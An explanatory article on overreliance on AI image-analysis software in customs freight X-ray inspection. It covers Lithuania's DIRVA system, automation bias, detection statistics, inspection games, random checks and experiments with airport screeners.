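# Overreliance on AI scanners in port and freight security

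## How freight scanning works and where AI enters it

Customs and border agencies inspect much of their freight without opening it, a practice usually called non-intrusive inspection. They pass a truck, railway wagon or container through an X-ray scanner or similar device, and an officer checks the image for signs of drugs, weapons, undeclared goods or hidden people. Some agencies have added software, generally artificial intelligence (AI) trained on large collections of earlier scans, that analyses each image and flags loads that seem to need a closer look.

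Overreliance on such software means giving its output more weight than its accuracy justifies. An officer may release a load because the software raised no alarm, or stop studying low-scoring loads when traffic is heavy. Either habit leaves a gap in the inspection that a smuggler or a hostile state can exploit if it recurs.

Use of AI in customs is still uneven. In a July 2024 survey, 12 member administrations of the World Customs Organization (WCO) had adopted AI or machine learning, and 88 were developing or considering it, according to the WCO's *Case study on the adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning* (2025). The case study covers China, where the customs service has worked on automatic image analysis since 2014.

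### From cargo data to release

An inspection starts before the load reaches the border, when traders and carriers declare what they are sending. Customs officers or their software compare these declarations with past inspections and intelligence to pick out risky loads. China Customs uses a program called TianXuan, which scores each declaration in real time on 105 risk indicators and issues inspection instructions automatically. According to the World Customs Organization, it went into use at 260 ports in November 2023. Human sources still matter a great deal. Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report* attributes the detection of 81% of cigarette smuggling cases to criminal intelligence.

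In some countries, this first step also determines which loads are scanned. India scans only the consignments that its central targeting office has selected by risk, as Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar explain in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (2026). If the risk rules don't select a container there, officers have no image of its contents to examine, however good the image software is.

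*Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit of American land crossings by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the later steps in detail. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) long reserved its large scanners for vehicles that an officer had picked out after interviewing the driver. Since 2020 it has been placing scanners ahead of the interview to scan far more traffic. By February 2025 it was scanning 32% of commercial vehicles at the southwest border. The truck drives through a portal, and officers at a command centre check the image for anomalies, areas that do not fit the rest of the vehicle or its cargo. They send their finding to the officer at the booth, who refers the truck for further examination if they found an anomaly. The booth officer carries out the ordinary checks in any case, and may refer a truck whose image showed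 no anomalies.

An anomaly is only a reason to look further. Officers first try to locate it with dogs, handheld X-ray devices, density meters or small cameras that reach into closed spaces. Then they search by hand, which can mean unloading the cargo and taking apart or drilling into the vehicle. If they find an unknown substance, a chemical analyser helps to identify it. Scanning is meant to spare most loads this slow and expensive process, so a load is released unless someone finds a reason to hold it.

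More scanning also gives officers more images to review. CBP officials told GAO that their trial projects had taught them how long officers need to review the images, and that the new scanners required additional officers. Dutch Customs described similar pressure in its presentation *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023), which lists growing numbers of declarations and inspections alongside a shortage of staff. AI enters the process at the review stage, as software that reads the images.

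### What an X-ray image shows

The most common kind of freight scanner sends X-rays through the load to a detector on the other side. Thick or dense material lets fewer rays through and appears darker in the image. Where no rays get through, the image is black and doesn't show what is there.

Many systems add colour to the image. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard scheme for airport baggage. The machine estimates a material's atomic number from the rays that pass through it, then sorts the material into one of three bands. Orange marks light, mostly organic matter, including food, cloth and most explosives. Blue marks metals, and green marks materials in between. These colours are a convention that screeners have to learn to interpret.

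Overlapping objects cause much of the difficulty in reading a scan. X-rays pass partly through all but the densest objects, so a single point in the image can show several objects lying one behind another. The machine colours that point according to the average of their atomic numbers, and the colour may match none of them. The reader has to separate the objects mentally before identifying any of them. In experiments by Donnelly and colleagues, people found fewer targets and took longer as overlap increased. They took longer still with transparent objects, because the shapes were visible but mixed together and they had to try several ways of grouping them.

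In a backscatter scanner, the detector sits on the same side of the load as the source and picks up rays that bounce back. The resulting images show light organic material more clearly, but the rays do not reach far into thick or dense cargo. Transmission images, the shadow pictures, show steel clearly but light materials only faintly. GAO notes that many of CBP's systems produce both kinds of image because vehicles and their contents vary so much.

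Objects overlap in a scan of a container as they do in a scan of a suitcase, and the beam usually crosses more material because a container or wagon is much deeper than a bag. A screener can predict almost nothing about how a traveller has packed, but a container full of one product tends to produce a regular pattern that a foreign object interrupts. A mixed consignment has no such pattern, and an odd shape in it may be just another item on the packing list. Indian Customs has built software around this difference between uniform and mixed loads. One of its models checks whether an image is as uniform as the declared goods would suggest, another locates particular objects, and a third compares the weight with what the declared goods should weigh.

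### DIRVA, a Lithuanian example

Lithuania guards part of the European Union's external border, and its customs analysts read scans from the border posts at a central headquarters. They use DIRVA, which the Lithuanian company Novian built to order under a contract dated 30 October 2023 (Tenders Electronic Daily, 2023). Developing and introducing the system took about two years and cost about €2.2 million, according to the World Trade Organization case study *Smarter Screening*.

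Before DIRVA, the analysts looked at every image themselves. When all border posts are open, there are around 1,000 images a day of trucks and railway wagons. A train can have about 60 wagons, and the analysts have up to 30 minutes to check it. That allows about 30 seconds per wagon if one analyst checks the whole train, or a minute if two share it. Donnelly and colleagues estimate that airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on a tray, but a tray holds a few personal belongings, while a wagon can hold tonnes of goods.

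The analysts could not spend the full 30 seconds on the image because they also had to match each wagon to its customs declaration by hand, comparing wagon numbers, documents and scanning dates across several incompatible systems. A mistake could send inspectors to the wrong wagon while the suspicious one continued its journey.

Reading the scans of a freight train can take much longer than making them. The scanner at Kena, on the line from Belarus, works automatically on trains moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, as LRT (2022), the Lithuanian public broadcaster, reported when trials began. It runs day and night without stopping traffic, according to the Lithuanian Interior Ministry's *Freight trains from Stasylos will be diverted to Kena*. At full speed, 60 wagons of about 15 metres each would pass in about a minute, but reading their scans takes up to half an hour.

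DIRVA now opens a case for each scanned vehicle or wagon and goes through a fixed sequence:

1. It checks whether the image is good enough to use and, if not, indicates why the vehicle needs a new scan.
2. It identifies the type of vehicle, distinguishing nine categories of railway wagon as well as road vehicles such as trucks, and selects the analysis program for that type.
3. It extracts the wagon or vehicle number from the pictures, comparing both sides of a wagon where it can, and finds the matching declaration, with the scanning date as a further check.
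4. It analyses the X-ray image for anomalies, gives the load a risk score as a percentage, and draws a box around any suspected undeclared item.
5. It ranks the vehicles or wagons by risk.

An analyst then decides whether to order a new scan and whether inspectors should open the vehicle. DIRVA makes no binding decisions. The results of physical inspections go back into the system, where Lithuanian Customs can use them to evaluate the software and train it further. The system is also linked to Import Control System 2, the EU system through which traders file safety and security data before goods arrive.

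The first three steps automate clerical work, such as matching documents, which leaves the analyst more of the 30 seconds to look at the image. But the steps depend on one another. If the software mistakes the type of wagon, it selects the wrong analysis program, and that error may lead to a high score two steps later. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how rare contraband is, so a score of 80% does not by itself mean that 80 in 100 such wagons hold contraband.

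During 2025, Lithuania had only four road checkpoints open on its borders with Russia and Belarus, after several closures. Lithuanian Customs X-rayed 76,846 railway wagons and 101,728 road vehicles that year, an average of roughly 490 a day, which is about half the analysts' workload when all posts are open. That makes 2025 a weak guide to how analysts will use a ranking under full traffic. The service was still short of staff at the end of the year, with 1,893 employees and 370 vacancies.

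### Ways to divide the work

DIRVA is one of several possible arrangements, and they differ mainly in which images a person still looks at.

With a plain automated aid, the officer reads every image and also receives the software's results. At Indian Customs, for example, officers use both their own expertise and the software's results to mark each image "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Utpat and colleagues report that detection has become more accurate and cite a higher "hit rate", by which they mean the share of the software's predictions that led to the discovery of an irregularity. The term more often means the share of threat-bearing loads that the system flags. The Indian measure excludes missed loads, so it cannot show whether officers now overlook fewer of them.

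Ranking, as in DIRVA, also lets the officer view every image, but the officer starts with the loads that the software rates riskiest.

Under alarm-only viewing, people look only at the scans that the software has flagged, and the rest are cleared without human review. China may be moving toward this. Some customs districts there are trying out what the World Customs Organization (WCO) calls "primary analysis by machine and supplementary analysis by expert", with the eventual aim of replacing people. This is alarm-only viewing only if the experts no longer see images that the machine has cleared. China Customs reports that the software is as accurate as an officer with two or three years' experience, and that staffing has fallen by 57% at some sites. A study mission collected these figures, and the WCO does not endorse them. Cuts on that scale matter for overreliance because an office that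 has lost over half its image readers cannot easily go back to reading every scan if the software turns out to be missing something.

With automated decision, every alarm sends the load to further examination, and nobody can cancel it. This prevents staff from hastily dismissing correct alarms, but they must also examine every load that sets off a false one. With alarm-only viewing, people see only the images that set off an alarm. If an agency combined the two methods, no person would read any images, because the alarm alone would decide which loads are examined further.

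A single shift may combine fully automated, partly automated and human interpretation of scans. Dutch Customs has asked for all three side by side in one user interface. That would let an agency use software for the goods it recognizes well and people for the rest. According to slides for a NASA-hosted talk on automation failures, a higher degree of automation generally brings greater benefits when it works and worse trouble when it fails.

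### How a ranking turns into not looking

Under time pressure, ranking can become close to alarm-only viewing without anyone choosing this, even though it seems like the mild option because the analyst keeps the final say on every load.

By the Lithuanian figures, one analyst has 30 minutes for 60 ranked wagons. If the analyst spends two minutes on each of the top ten, ten minutes remain for the other 50, or 12 seconds each. If the top ten take three minutes each, no time remains for the rest. The analyst has broken no rule, and on paper a person decided about all 60 wagons, even though the analyst never reached 50 of them.

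Under a formal alarm-only system, somebody has to set a threshold and can be asked to defend it. Here the threshold changes with the volume of traffic, so the same wagon with the same score gets a careful look on a quiet night and none on a busy morning. An agency would have to work out its threshold from records of what analysts opened.

There is still a good argument for ranking. Analysts have little time under any method, and one who gives every wagon 30 seconds may study none of them properly. If the ranking is good, the skipped wagons are the ones that least needed attention. The WTO makes much the same case for DIRVA, saying that undeclared goods were more likely to pass without sufficient inspection when there was no reliable way to prioritise.

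The safety of relying on the ranking therefore depends on how much contraband is in low-ranked wagons, which ordinary inspections are poorly suited to measuring. Only wagons that inspectors physically check produce results. If analysts mostly choose these from the top of the ranking, the results will show the software's false alarms and successes but very few of its misses. DIRVA stores the software's output together with records of user actions, which would allow Lithuanian Customs to check how many low-ranked images its analysts opened. To find out what the analysts missed, inspectors would have to physically check some wagons that nobody suspected.

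### Automation bias, complacency and related terms

Psychologists studied overreliance on machines long before customs services bought image software. The standard distinctions come from Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which reviews experiments on how people work with automated systems and decision aids.

Automation bias means giving an automated aid's output too much weight, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, an analyst releases a wagon with a visible irregularity in its load because the software drew no box, which can let contraband in. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid when it is wrong. For example, the software draws a box around an ordinary machine part, and the analyst orders the wagon opened even though the declaration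 lists that part. This takes up time that inspectors could have used to check another load.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. An analyst who only glances at the low-ranked wagons of one train while sorting out the paperwork for a second is complacent, even if all those wagons turn out to be harmless. Because nothing goes wrong on most days, complacency is hard to notice from results alone. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A customs analyst with new scans arriving is in roughly that position.

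Complacency and automation bias overlap, and the review attributes both largely to attention. It found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects novices, experts and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. The review covers automation in general, so it gives reason to expect these errors in freight scanning but does not measure how common they are there.

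Two further terms describe how operators respond to the software. Compliance is how often an operator acts on an alarm. If the software flags 20 trucks in a shift and the officer sends 18 of them for examination, compliance is 90%. Reliance is how far an operator treats the absence of an alarm as a sign that the load is harmless. An officer who studied each truck for 30 seconds before the software arrived, and now studies unflagged trucks for five, has come to rely on it more. Compliance can fall while reliance stays high. For example, after a run of false alarms over harmless machinery, an officer may begin to dismiss alarms but still trust the software when it raises none. High compliance or reliance is not a fault if the software is accurate enough to justify it.

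In computer security, an attack surface is all the points at which an adversary could influence a system or exploit its weaknesses. At a freight post these include the declarations used for risk scoring, the scanner and its network connections, the companies that supply and maintain the equipment, the stored images and inspection results from which the software learns, and the people who act on its output. These people were targets before AI was introduced. Lithuanian Customs recorded eight attempts to bribe its officers in 2025, and nine officers came under formal suspicion of corruption-related offences. China Customs says that using the same image software algorithm in every office helps by narrowing officers' discretion, and with it the room for corruption. However, a weakness in a shared algorithm is present in every office that uses it.

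## What probability and game theory predict

Probability theory shows how many threats would get through under each way of dividing the work between officers and software. Game theory shows how smugglers would respond. Both start from assumed figures, so neither can establish how often real officers make mistakes, but they show which figures matter and which common measures are misleading.

A hypothetical port scans 10,000 loads, 10 of which contain contraband. Its software has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

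### Misses against false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains it for airport screening. Images with a threat give the screener more evidence of one on average, but some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. The screener therefore needs a cut-off, called the decision criterion, and flags every image whose evidence exceeds it.

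A reader who lowers the criterion for flagging a load finds more threats but also raises more false alarms. Flagging every load would give hit and false alarm rates of 100%, so a hit rate alone does not measure skill.

Sensitivity is how well the reader separates the two groups, wherever the criterion lies. The usual measure is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the port's software, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. With a different criterion, the same software could find 95% of contraband with 10% false alarms, or 80% with just under 2%. Increasing the detection rate from 90% to 95% would catch, on average, half a load more of contraband among the 10,000 and cause about 500 more false alarms.

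This calculation assumes that evidence varies equally among harmless and dangerous images. Sterchi and colleagues found that this is wrong for professional screeners. When they told 31 screeners to flag more freely, d′ fell, although the screeners were no worse at telling the images apart. This is probably because prohibited items differ in difficulty, which spreads the evidence for dangerous images more widely. They recommend also calculating a corrected measure, d_a, that gives the false alarm term half the weight. Contraband in freight is at least as varied as prohibited items in baggage. If the port's software follows the pattern they found, raising its hit rate to 95% would raise its false alarm rate to about 18% instead of 10%.

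### Why most alarms are wrong

The software flags 9 of the 10 loads with contraband. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless loads, which is about 500. Of roughly 509 alarms, 9 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 1.8%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × prevalence) ÷ (hit rate × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The alarms are still informative, because a flagged load has about a 1 in 57 chance of containing contraband, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a load picked at random and about 1 in 9,500 for an unflagged load. But an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time, and one who released every unflagged load would almost never be wrong. Officers at this port would therefore learn from daily experience to ignore alarms and to trust the scanner when it raises none.

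With the same software, 15% of alarms would be correct at a prevalence of 1%, and 95% at a prevalence of 50%. Laboratory tests often use rates near 50%. Sterchi and colleagues, for example, put a prohibited item in 64 of their 128 images. Software whose alarms are nearly all correct in such a test can produce nearly all false alarms at a port. For half the port's alarms to be correct, the software's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

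Low predictive value changes how people respond to alarms. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) found that when 30% of alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. In the invented port, 1.8% of alarms are correct.

Opening all 509 flagged loads would mean about 57 examinations for each find. That makes sense if missing an illicit load does more harm than 57 examinations, which is easy to argue for a bomb but harder for cigarettes.

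### Combining an officer's reading with the software's

We now add an officer who, reading scans without the software, finds 80% of the contraband and wrongly flags 5% of harmless loads. We first assume that the officer's errors are independent of the software's.

If the officer reads every image without seeing the software's result, and a flag from either is enough to send a load for examination, contraband gets through only when both miss it. That happens in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases, so the hit rate is 98%.

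If the officer simply accepts the software's verdict, the hit rate is 90%, the same as if the decision were automated and nobody read the images.

If the officer views only loads that trigger an alarm and can cancel alarms, a threat is caught only when the software flags the load and the officer agrees. The hit rate is 90% × 80% = 72%, lower than either the officer or the software would achieve alone.

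| Rule | Contraband loads found (of 10) | Harmless loads examined (of 9,990) | Images an officer must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can flag | 9.8 | 974 | 10,000 |
| Software's verdict stands | 9.0 | 500 | none |
| Officer alone | 8.0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Alarm-only viewing, officer can cancel | 7.2 | 25 | 509 |
| Second officer breaks ties | 9.3 | 72 | 10,000, plus about 950 second readings |

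Alarm-only viewing cuts the reading by 95% and nearly eliminates needless examinations, which explains its appeal to a busy port, but it misses nearly three loads in ten. Counting only misses and needless examinations, it is the best of the three arrangements if a missed load does less harm than about 260 needless examinations. Between about 260 and 590, letting the software's verdict stand is best, and above that, letting either flag is best.

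The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the same choice in organisations, asking how many reviewers should have to approve a proposal. Requiring everyone's approval keeps out more bad proposals but rejects more good ones. In freight, approval means release, so the strict rule is to let either reader flag a load. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) builds on this work and shows that the best rule becomes stricter as bad cases become more common or more harmful. An agency looking for both cigarettes and explosives might therefore want a different rule for each, even with the same scanner and staff.

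The last row of the table follows a method from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026). One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* tested this method on 10 datasets, including skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest, and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. The method with separate judgments was more accurate on all 10, by 4.45 percentage points overall. None of the datasets involved freight, and 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person, depending on the dataset, against about 10% at the invented port.

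*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) found that people with an automated aid performed about as well as if they had deferred to it half the time and used their own judgment the other half. At the port, the same mix would give a hit rate of 85%, lower than the software's alone.

### When both miss the same loads

The 98% figure holds only if the officer finds 80% of the contraband loads that the software misses, the same share as for other contraband loads. This is unlikely because both work from the same image, and contraband that barely shows in it is hard for either to find.

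Suppose the officer finds only 40% of the contraband the software misses. The combined hit rate is then 90% + (40% × 10%) = 94%, and the share of contraband that gets through triples from 2% to 6%. The hit rate for alarm-only viewing would rise from 72% to 76%, because an officer who still finds 80% of contraband overall must be agreeing with more of the correct alarms. If the officer found none of what the software misses, the second reading would add nothing to the software's 90%.

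Overreliance can also reduce the share of the software's misses that officers catch. An officer who barely glances at unflagged loads may find only 40% of them, even if a careful officer could find most. The agency could not tell from the number of missed loads whether to train its officers, give them more time or buy a better scanner.

Berger and colleagues found clear signs of shared errors. A second person working without AI advice gave the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. If the errors had been independent, the two figures would have been about equal.

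More software does not necessarily solve this. Li and Hai had 28 language models judge facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Models from different families had error correlations of around 0.6, where 1 means identical. Repeated runs of one model had correlations close to 1, and a majority vote among three runs barely reduced errors. These were text models, so the numbers do not apply to X-ray software, but a port that runs the same image software twice should expect just as little from the second pass.

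Agreement between the scanner and the officer is also less convincing than it looks when both rely on the same evidence. At the port, an alarm multiplies the odds of contraband by 18 (90% ÷ 5%), and the officer's own suspicion multiplies them by 16 (80% ÷ 5%). If the two are independent, a load that both flag has a 22% chance of containing contraband. If both are reacting to the same dark shape, the chance stays near 2%, about what it was after the alarm alone.

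Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In their model, a person who weighs both sources correctly is at least as accurate as the better of the two, but one who counts shared evidence twice can do worse than when working alone. With enough overlap, a more capable AI makes the result worse still. Trusting the AI somewhat too little can compensate for the double counting, so teaching officers to trust good software more could backfire if they don't also understand the overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a compatible result, that less of what the AI contributes is safe to use when human and AI errors tend to coincide.

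### When smugglers adapt

A hit rate is an average over different concealment methods, and smugglers choose how often each method is used. Suppose the port's software finds 98% of contraband hidden by methods familiar from its training and 18% of contraband hidden by other methods. If nine in ten past cases used familiar methods, a test on those cases would give (90% × 98%) + (10% × 18%) = 90%. If smugglers then divided their loads equally between familiar and unfamiliar methods, the hit rate would fall to 58%. If they used only unfamiliar methods, it would fall to 18%. A new test on the old cases would still give 90%, because the software would not have changed.

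Past seizures also leave out everything that nobody found. If every seizure began with a software alarm, rerunning the same software on the seized loads would give a hit rate of 100%, however much contraband had got through. An agency can avoid this by testing the software on cases that came from other sources, such as informants, or on test loads of its own.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) uses the term adversarial drift for changes that fraudsters make in response to the detection system and its investigators, and natural drift for changes in honest customers' behaviour. At ports, natural drift would include changes in trade routes or packaging, which could raise the false alarm rate even if smugglers did nothing new.

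Smugglers can also change what they declare, which matters where software compares the image with the paperwork. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study information that is easy to fake but useful when people are honest. In earlier models, the institution could only give such information less weight or discard it. They argue that it may be worth keeping if the institution can also verify it.

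In their example, an applicant can qualify honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report for 0.2, and getting caught costs 2. If checks catch 5% of fakes, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + (5% × 2) = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. If they catch 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant qualifies honestly even though the scoring rule hasn't changed. For a port, this means that how useful declarations are to the software depends on how often checks catch false ones.

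### A simple inspection game

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector and someone who may break the rules. They grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995). Some versions model smuggling. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes one in which customs has one or two patrol boats, and an extension in which the smuggler can pay to avoid capture, which is a reasonable way to represent bribery.

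Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version simple enough to solve by hand. Honest trade is worth 0 to the trader. Smuggling brings a gain if nobody detects it and a loss if somebody does. With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and a probability of detection P, the expected value of smuggling is:

1 × (1 − P) − 4 × P = 1 − 5P

The smuggler's expected profit is zero when P, the probability of being caught, is 20%, and negative when P is higher. In general, the break-even probability is the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught.

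P is the chance that a smuggling attempt is detected, so it depends on both the share of loads scanned and the hit rate. If the port scans one load in three at random and its hit rate is 90%, P is 30%, which is enough to deter smuggling. Alarm-only viewing with cancellation lowers P to 24%, which is still enough. For the unfamiliar methods that the software finds only 18% of the time, P is 6%. Scanning every load would raise it only to 18%, and smuggling would still pay. Deterrence therefore depends on the hit rate against the method a smuggler would choose, which an average over past cases does not measure.

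False alarms make honesty less attractive because they subject honest traders to delays and searches. If the port scans every load and each false alarm reduces an honest trader's payoff by 1, honest trade has an expected value of −0.05, and the threshold rises from 20% to 21%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that an institution should check just enough to deter cheating, since further checking mainly produces more false accusations. They also find that an institution that isn't harmed by false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, even though society would be better off with milder penalties and more checks.

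In many inspection games, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If nobody smuggled, the agency would save money by not checking, but once it stopped, smuggling would become profitable again. In the stable outcome, the agency checks some of the time and traders smuggle some of the time. The agency can do better by announcing in advance how often or how strictly it will check, but never which loads it will pick, and then sticking to that policy. This is called inspector leadership. Avenhaus shows that the right announced policy can induce the other side to obey the rules even when false alarms are possible.

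### What random checks add

A fixed selection rule treats similar loads the same way every time, so anyone who learns which loads it favours can exploit it. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) made this argument in *Carnival Booth* about a US system that used profiles to choose airline passengers for closer checks, and concluded that the system was less secure than random searches.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that this conclusion requires the strong assumptions that the adversary has practically unlimited opportunities to learn about the rule and is never deterred by a poor chance of success. In one of their examples, an attacker who doesn't know how the system rates him succeeds 41% of the time. If he knows his rating before deciding, the figure falls to 32%, because an unfavourable rating makes him give up. So the case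 against fixed rules is weaker for adversaries who are easily deterred, and strongest for determined groups with many people or companies to use.

Random checks set a minimum for the chance of detection. Suppose the port opens 3% of its unflagged loads at random, about 285 of them, and opening a load always reveals any contraband. Against the unfamiliar methods, the chance of detection rises from 18% to 18% + (3% × 82%), or about 20.5%. That is just over the threshold in the inspection game. Fooling the software doesn't reduce the 3% chance of a random check, because those checks don't depend on its output.

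The random checks would almost never find anything. When the software finds 90% of contraband, only one of the port's roughly 9,500 unflagged loads contains any, and 285 random checks would find it about 3% of the time. The checks are useful because they deter smuggling and provide information about the software's misses. A count of seizures measures neither benefit, so a manager who judged the checks by seizures would abolish them.

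Random checks of unflagged loads are slow to reveal what the software misses. If 285 checks find nothing, the port can be 95% confident only that no more than about 100 of its unflagged loads contain contraband. Lowering that limit to about 10 would take some 2,850 checks. An agency would need months of results to tell good software from bad this way, and smugglers might change their methods in the meantime.

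Random selection also improves the data from which software learns. Insurers, for example, discover fraud only in the claims they investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates most suspicious. The model could settle on wrong estimates and keep them, because no evidence from other claims corrected them. The problem disappeared in the simulations when the insurer picked claims at random, giving every claim some chance of investigation and suspicious ones a higher chance. *Take a Chance* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar choice in customs fraud detection, between using what a model has already learned and inspecting other shipments to learn more.

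Checks that officers choose on a whim are not random in this sense. Avenhaus gives the example of public transport in Munich, where inspectors checked tickets about as often as the theory recommends. Fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors but brought in only about half of it. He suggests that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Limited resources can also make checks predictable. In the game that *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. Once the inspector has used them all, the other side runs no risk of inspection for the rest of the period. A port with a fixed monthly quota of random checks should therefore not let outsiders see how many are left.

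A random draw can also protect against corrupt officers if others can verify it. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012) describes a method for airport searches. The agency commits to a secret number, then officials roll dice in public, and the number and the dice together determine who will be searched that day. Nobody outside the agency can predict the selection, and after the agency reveals its number, anyone can confirm that the agency followed the rule. A port could use the same method to show that an officer hadn't left out a particular container.

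Random checks can work alongside selection by risk. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, basic screening catches 20% of attacks, thorough screening catches 85%, and the profile sends 60% of attackers to thorough screening, so the system stops 59% of attacks. If the profile sent 70% of attackers to thorough screening, the system would stop about 66%. If instead basic and thorough screening each caught ten percentage points more, it would stop 69%. The freight equivalent would be better ordinary checks for loads that neither the risk rules nor the image software selects.

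### Assumptions that fail at a working port

These calculations use a fixed 80% detection rate for the officer. In practice, the rate varies with time pressure and with how often threats appear, and the choice of rule affects both. At the invented port, contraband appears in 1 of every 1,000 images if the officer reads them all, and in 1 of every 57 if the officer reads only those that trigger an alarm. Studies of rare threats suggest that such differences affect attention, so the 72% detection rate for alarm-only viewing may be somewhat too low and the 98% for independent reading too high.

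Officers can also miss contraband in the loads they open. If they find only 80% of it, every detection figure falls by a fifth. The port's 20.5% would become about 16%, which is again below the threshold.

The inspection game also assumes that the person who decides to smuggle bears the loss. Often the driver goes to prison while the organiser loses one shipment. If that loss only equals the gain from a successful run, the deterrence threshold is 50% instead of 20%. Smugglers also rarely know the true chance of detection, so they act on what they believe it to be. Smugglers who give up on one port may move to another, so smuggling can fall locally without falling overall.

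For the most dangerous cargo, deterrence depends mainly on the penalty. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (2011) used public data to estimate whether inspecting only some containers could deter terrorists. It concluded that every container would probably have to be inspected unless the defending country could credibly threaten very costly retaliation. Shan and Zhuang (2014) object that an attacker may not believe a threat of retaliation announced in advance. A hostile state that expects nobody to trace a shipment back to it has little to lose beyond the shipment itself, so the threshold for deterring it could be close to 100%.

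## Experiments with screeners who use imperfect automated aids

The calculations above assumed that the officer had the same chance of finding contraband whatever the software indicated. To test how people behave, psychologists have shown them X-ray images of baggage and given them an automated aid whose errors were set in advance. The researchers know which images contain a threat, so they can count every miss, which a working port cannot do. The participants are usually students or trained airport screeners, and one group of Swiss psychologists has done much of the recent work.

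### Alarms that mark the wrong place

An automated aid miscues when it draws a box around the wrong part of an image that contains a threat elsewhere. This can lead a person's eyes away from the threat. In 2005, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan asked students to find knives in greyscale baggage images. Correct marks helped the students, especially when the aid was highly reliable, but they missed most of the knives when it miscued. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) followed up by testing whether professional screeners make the same mistake.

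In the experiment, 112 screeners from one international airport took part, and the analysis covered 99 of them, leaving out people with unusually low scores or incomplete sessions. Each screener judged 534 colour images of cabin bags, with 15 seconds per image. Bombs appeared in 12% of the images, guns in 6% and knives in 6%. The aid checked only for explosives. It marked 75% of the bombs and raised an alarm on 7% of the other images, which is realistic for airport equipment.

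All three groups of screeners received the same number of wrong alarms, but on different kinds of bags. One group received them only on harmless bags. Another received only miscues, in which the alarm marked the wrong part of an image that did contain a gun or knife. The third received an equal mixture of the two. The screeners knew in advance that all these errors could occur, but not how often each would.

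Miscues reduced the detection of knives by about 8 percentage points. Detection of guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, fell less, and only the group with mixed errors found significantly fewer of them. The loss for knives is an average over all the knife images, and even in the miscue-only group just half of those images carried a miscue. If the whole loss came from the miscued images, detection on them fell by about 16 points.

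Huegli and colleagues suggest that the wrong mark may have led screeners to stop searching too early. They didn't record eye movements, so they could not check this. CASRA, a Swiss research centre that supplied the images and simulator for this experiment, has since recorded where screeners look with and without an aid that marks guns and knives. In July 2026 it still said it would share its findings once it had analysed the data.

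Screeners who received only miscues did no worse than those who received a mixture, although they received twice as many miscues. For them, a wrong alarm always meant that the bag contained a gun or a knife somewhere else, and some may have worked this out. In the mixed group, as at an airport, a wrong alarm carried no such information. Huegli and colleagues cite studies of radiologists looking for breast cancer that found larger effects of miscues than their own study did. They think colour may have protected their screeners, since it makes some objects easier to pick out. An officer reading greyscale scans would not have that advantage.

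An aid designed to detect explosives caused the screeners in this experiment to miss more knives. Freight software that detects one class of contraband could likewise make officers worse at finding another, and a test that counted only the first class would not reveal this decline.

Marking the whole image instead of an exact spot avoids sending people to the wrong place, but it also removes much of the aid's value. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) compared a green circle around the suspected object with a green border around the entire image. People made better use of the circle. A more reliable circle improved their performance, while a more reliable border made little difference.

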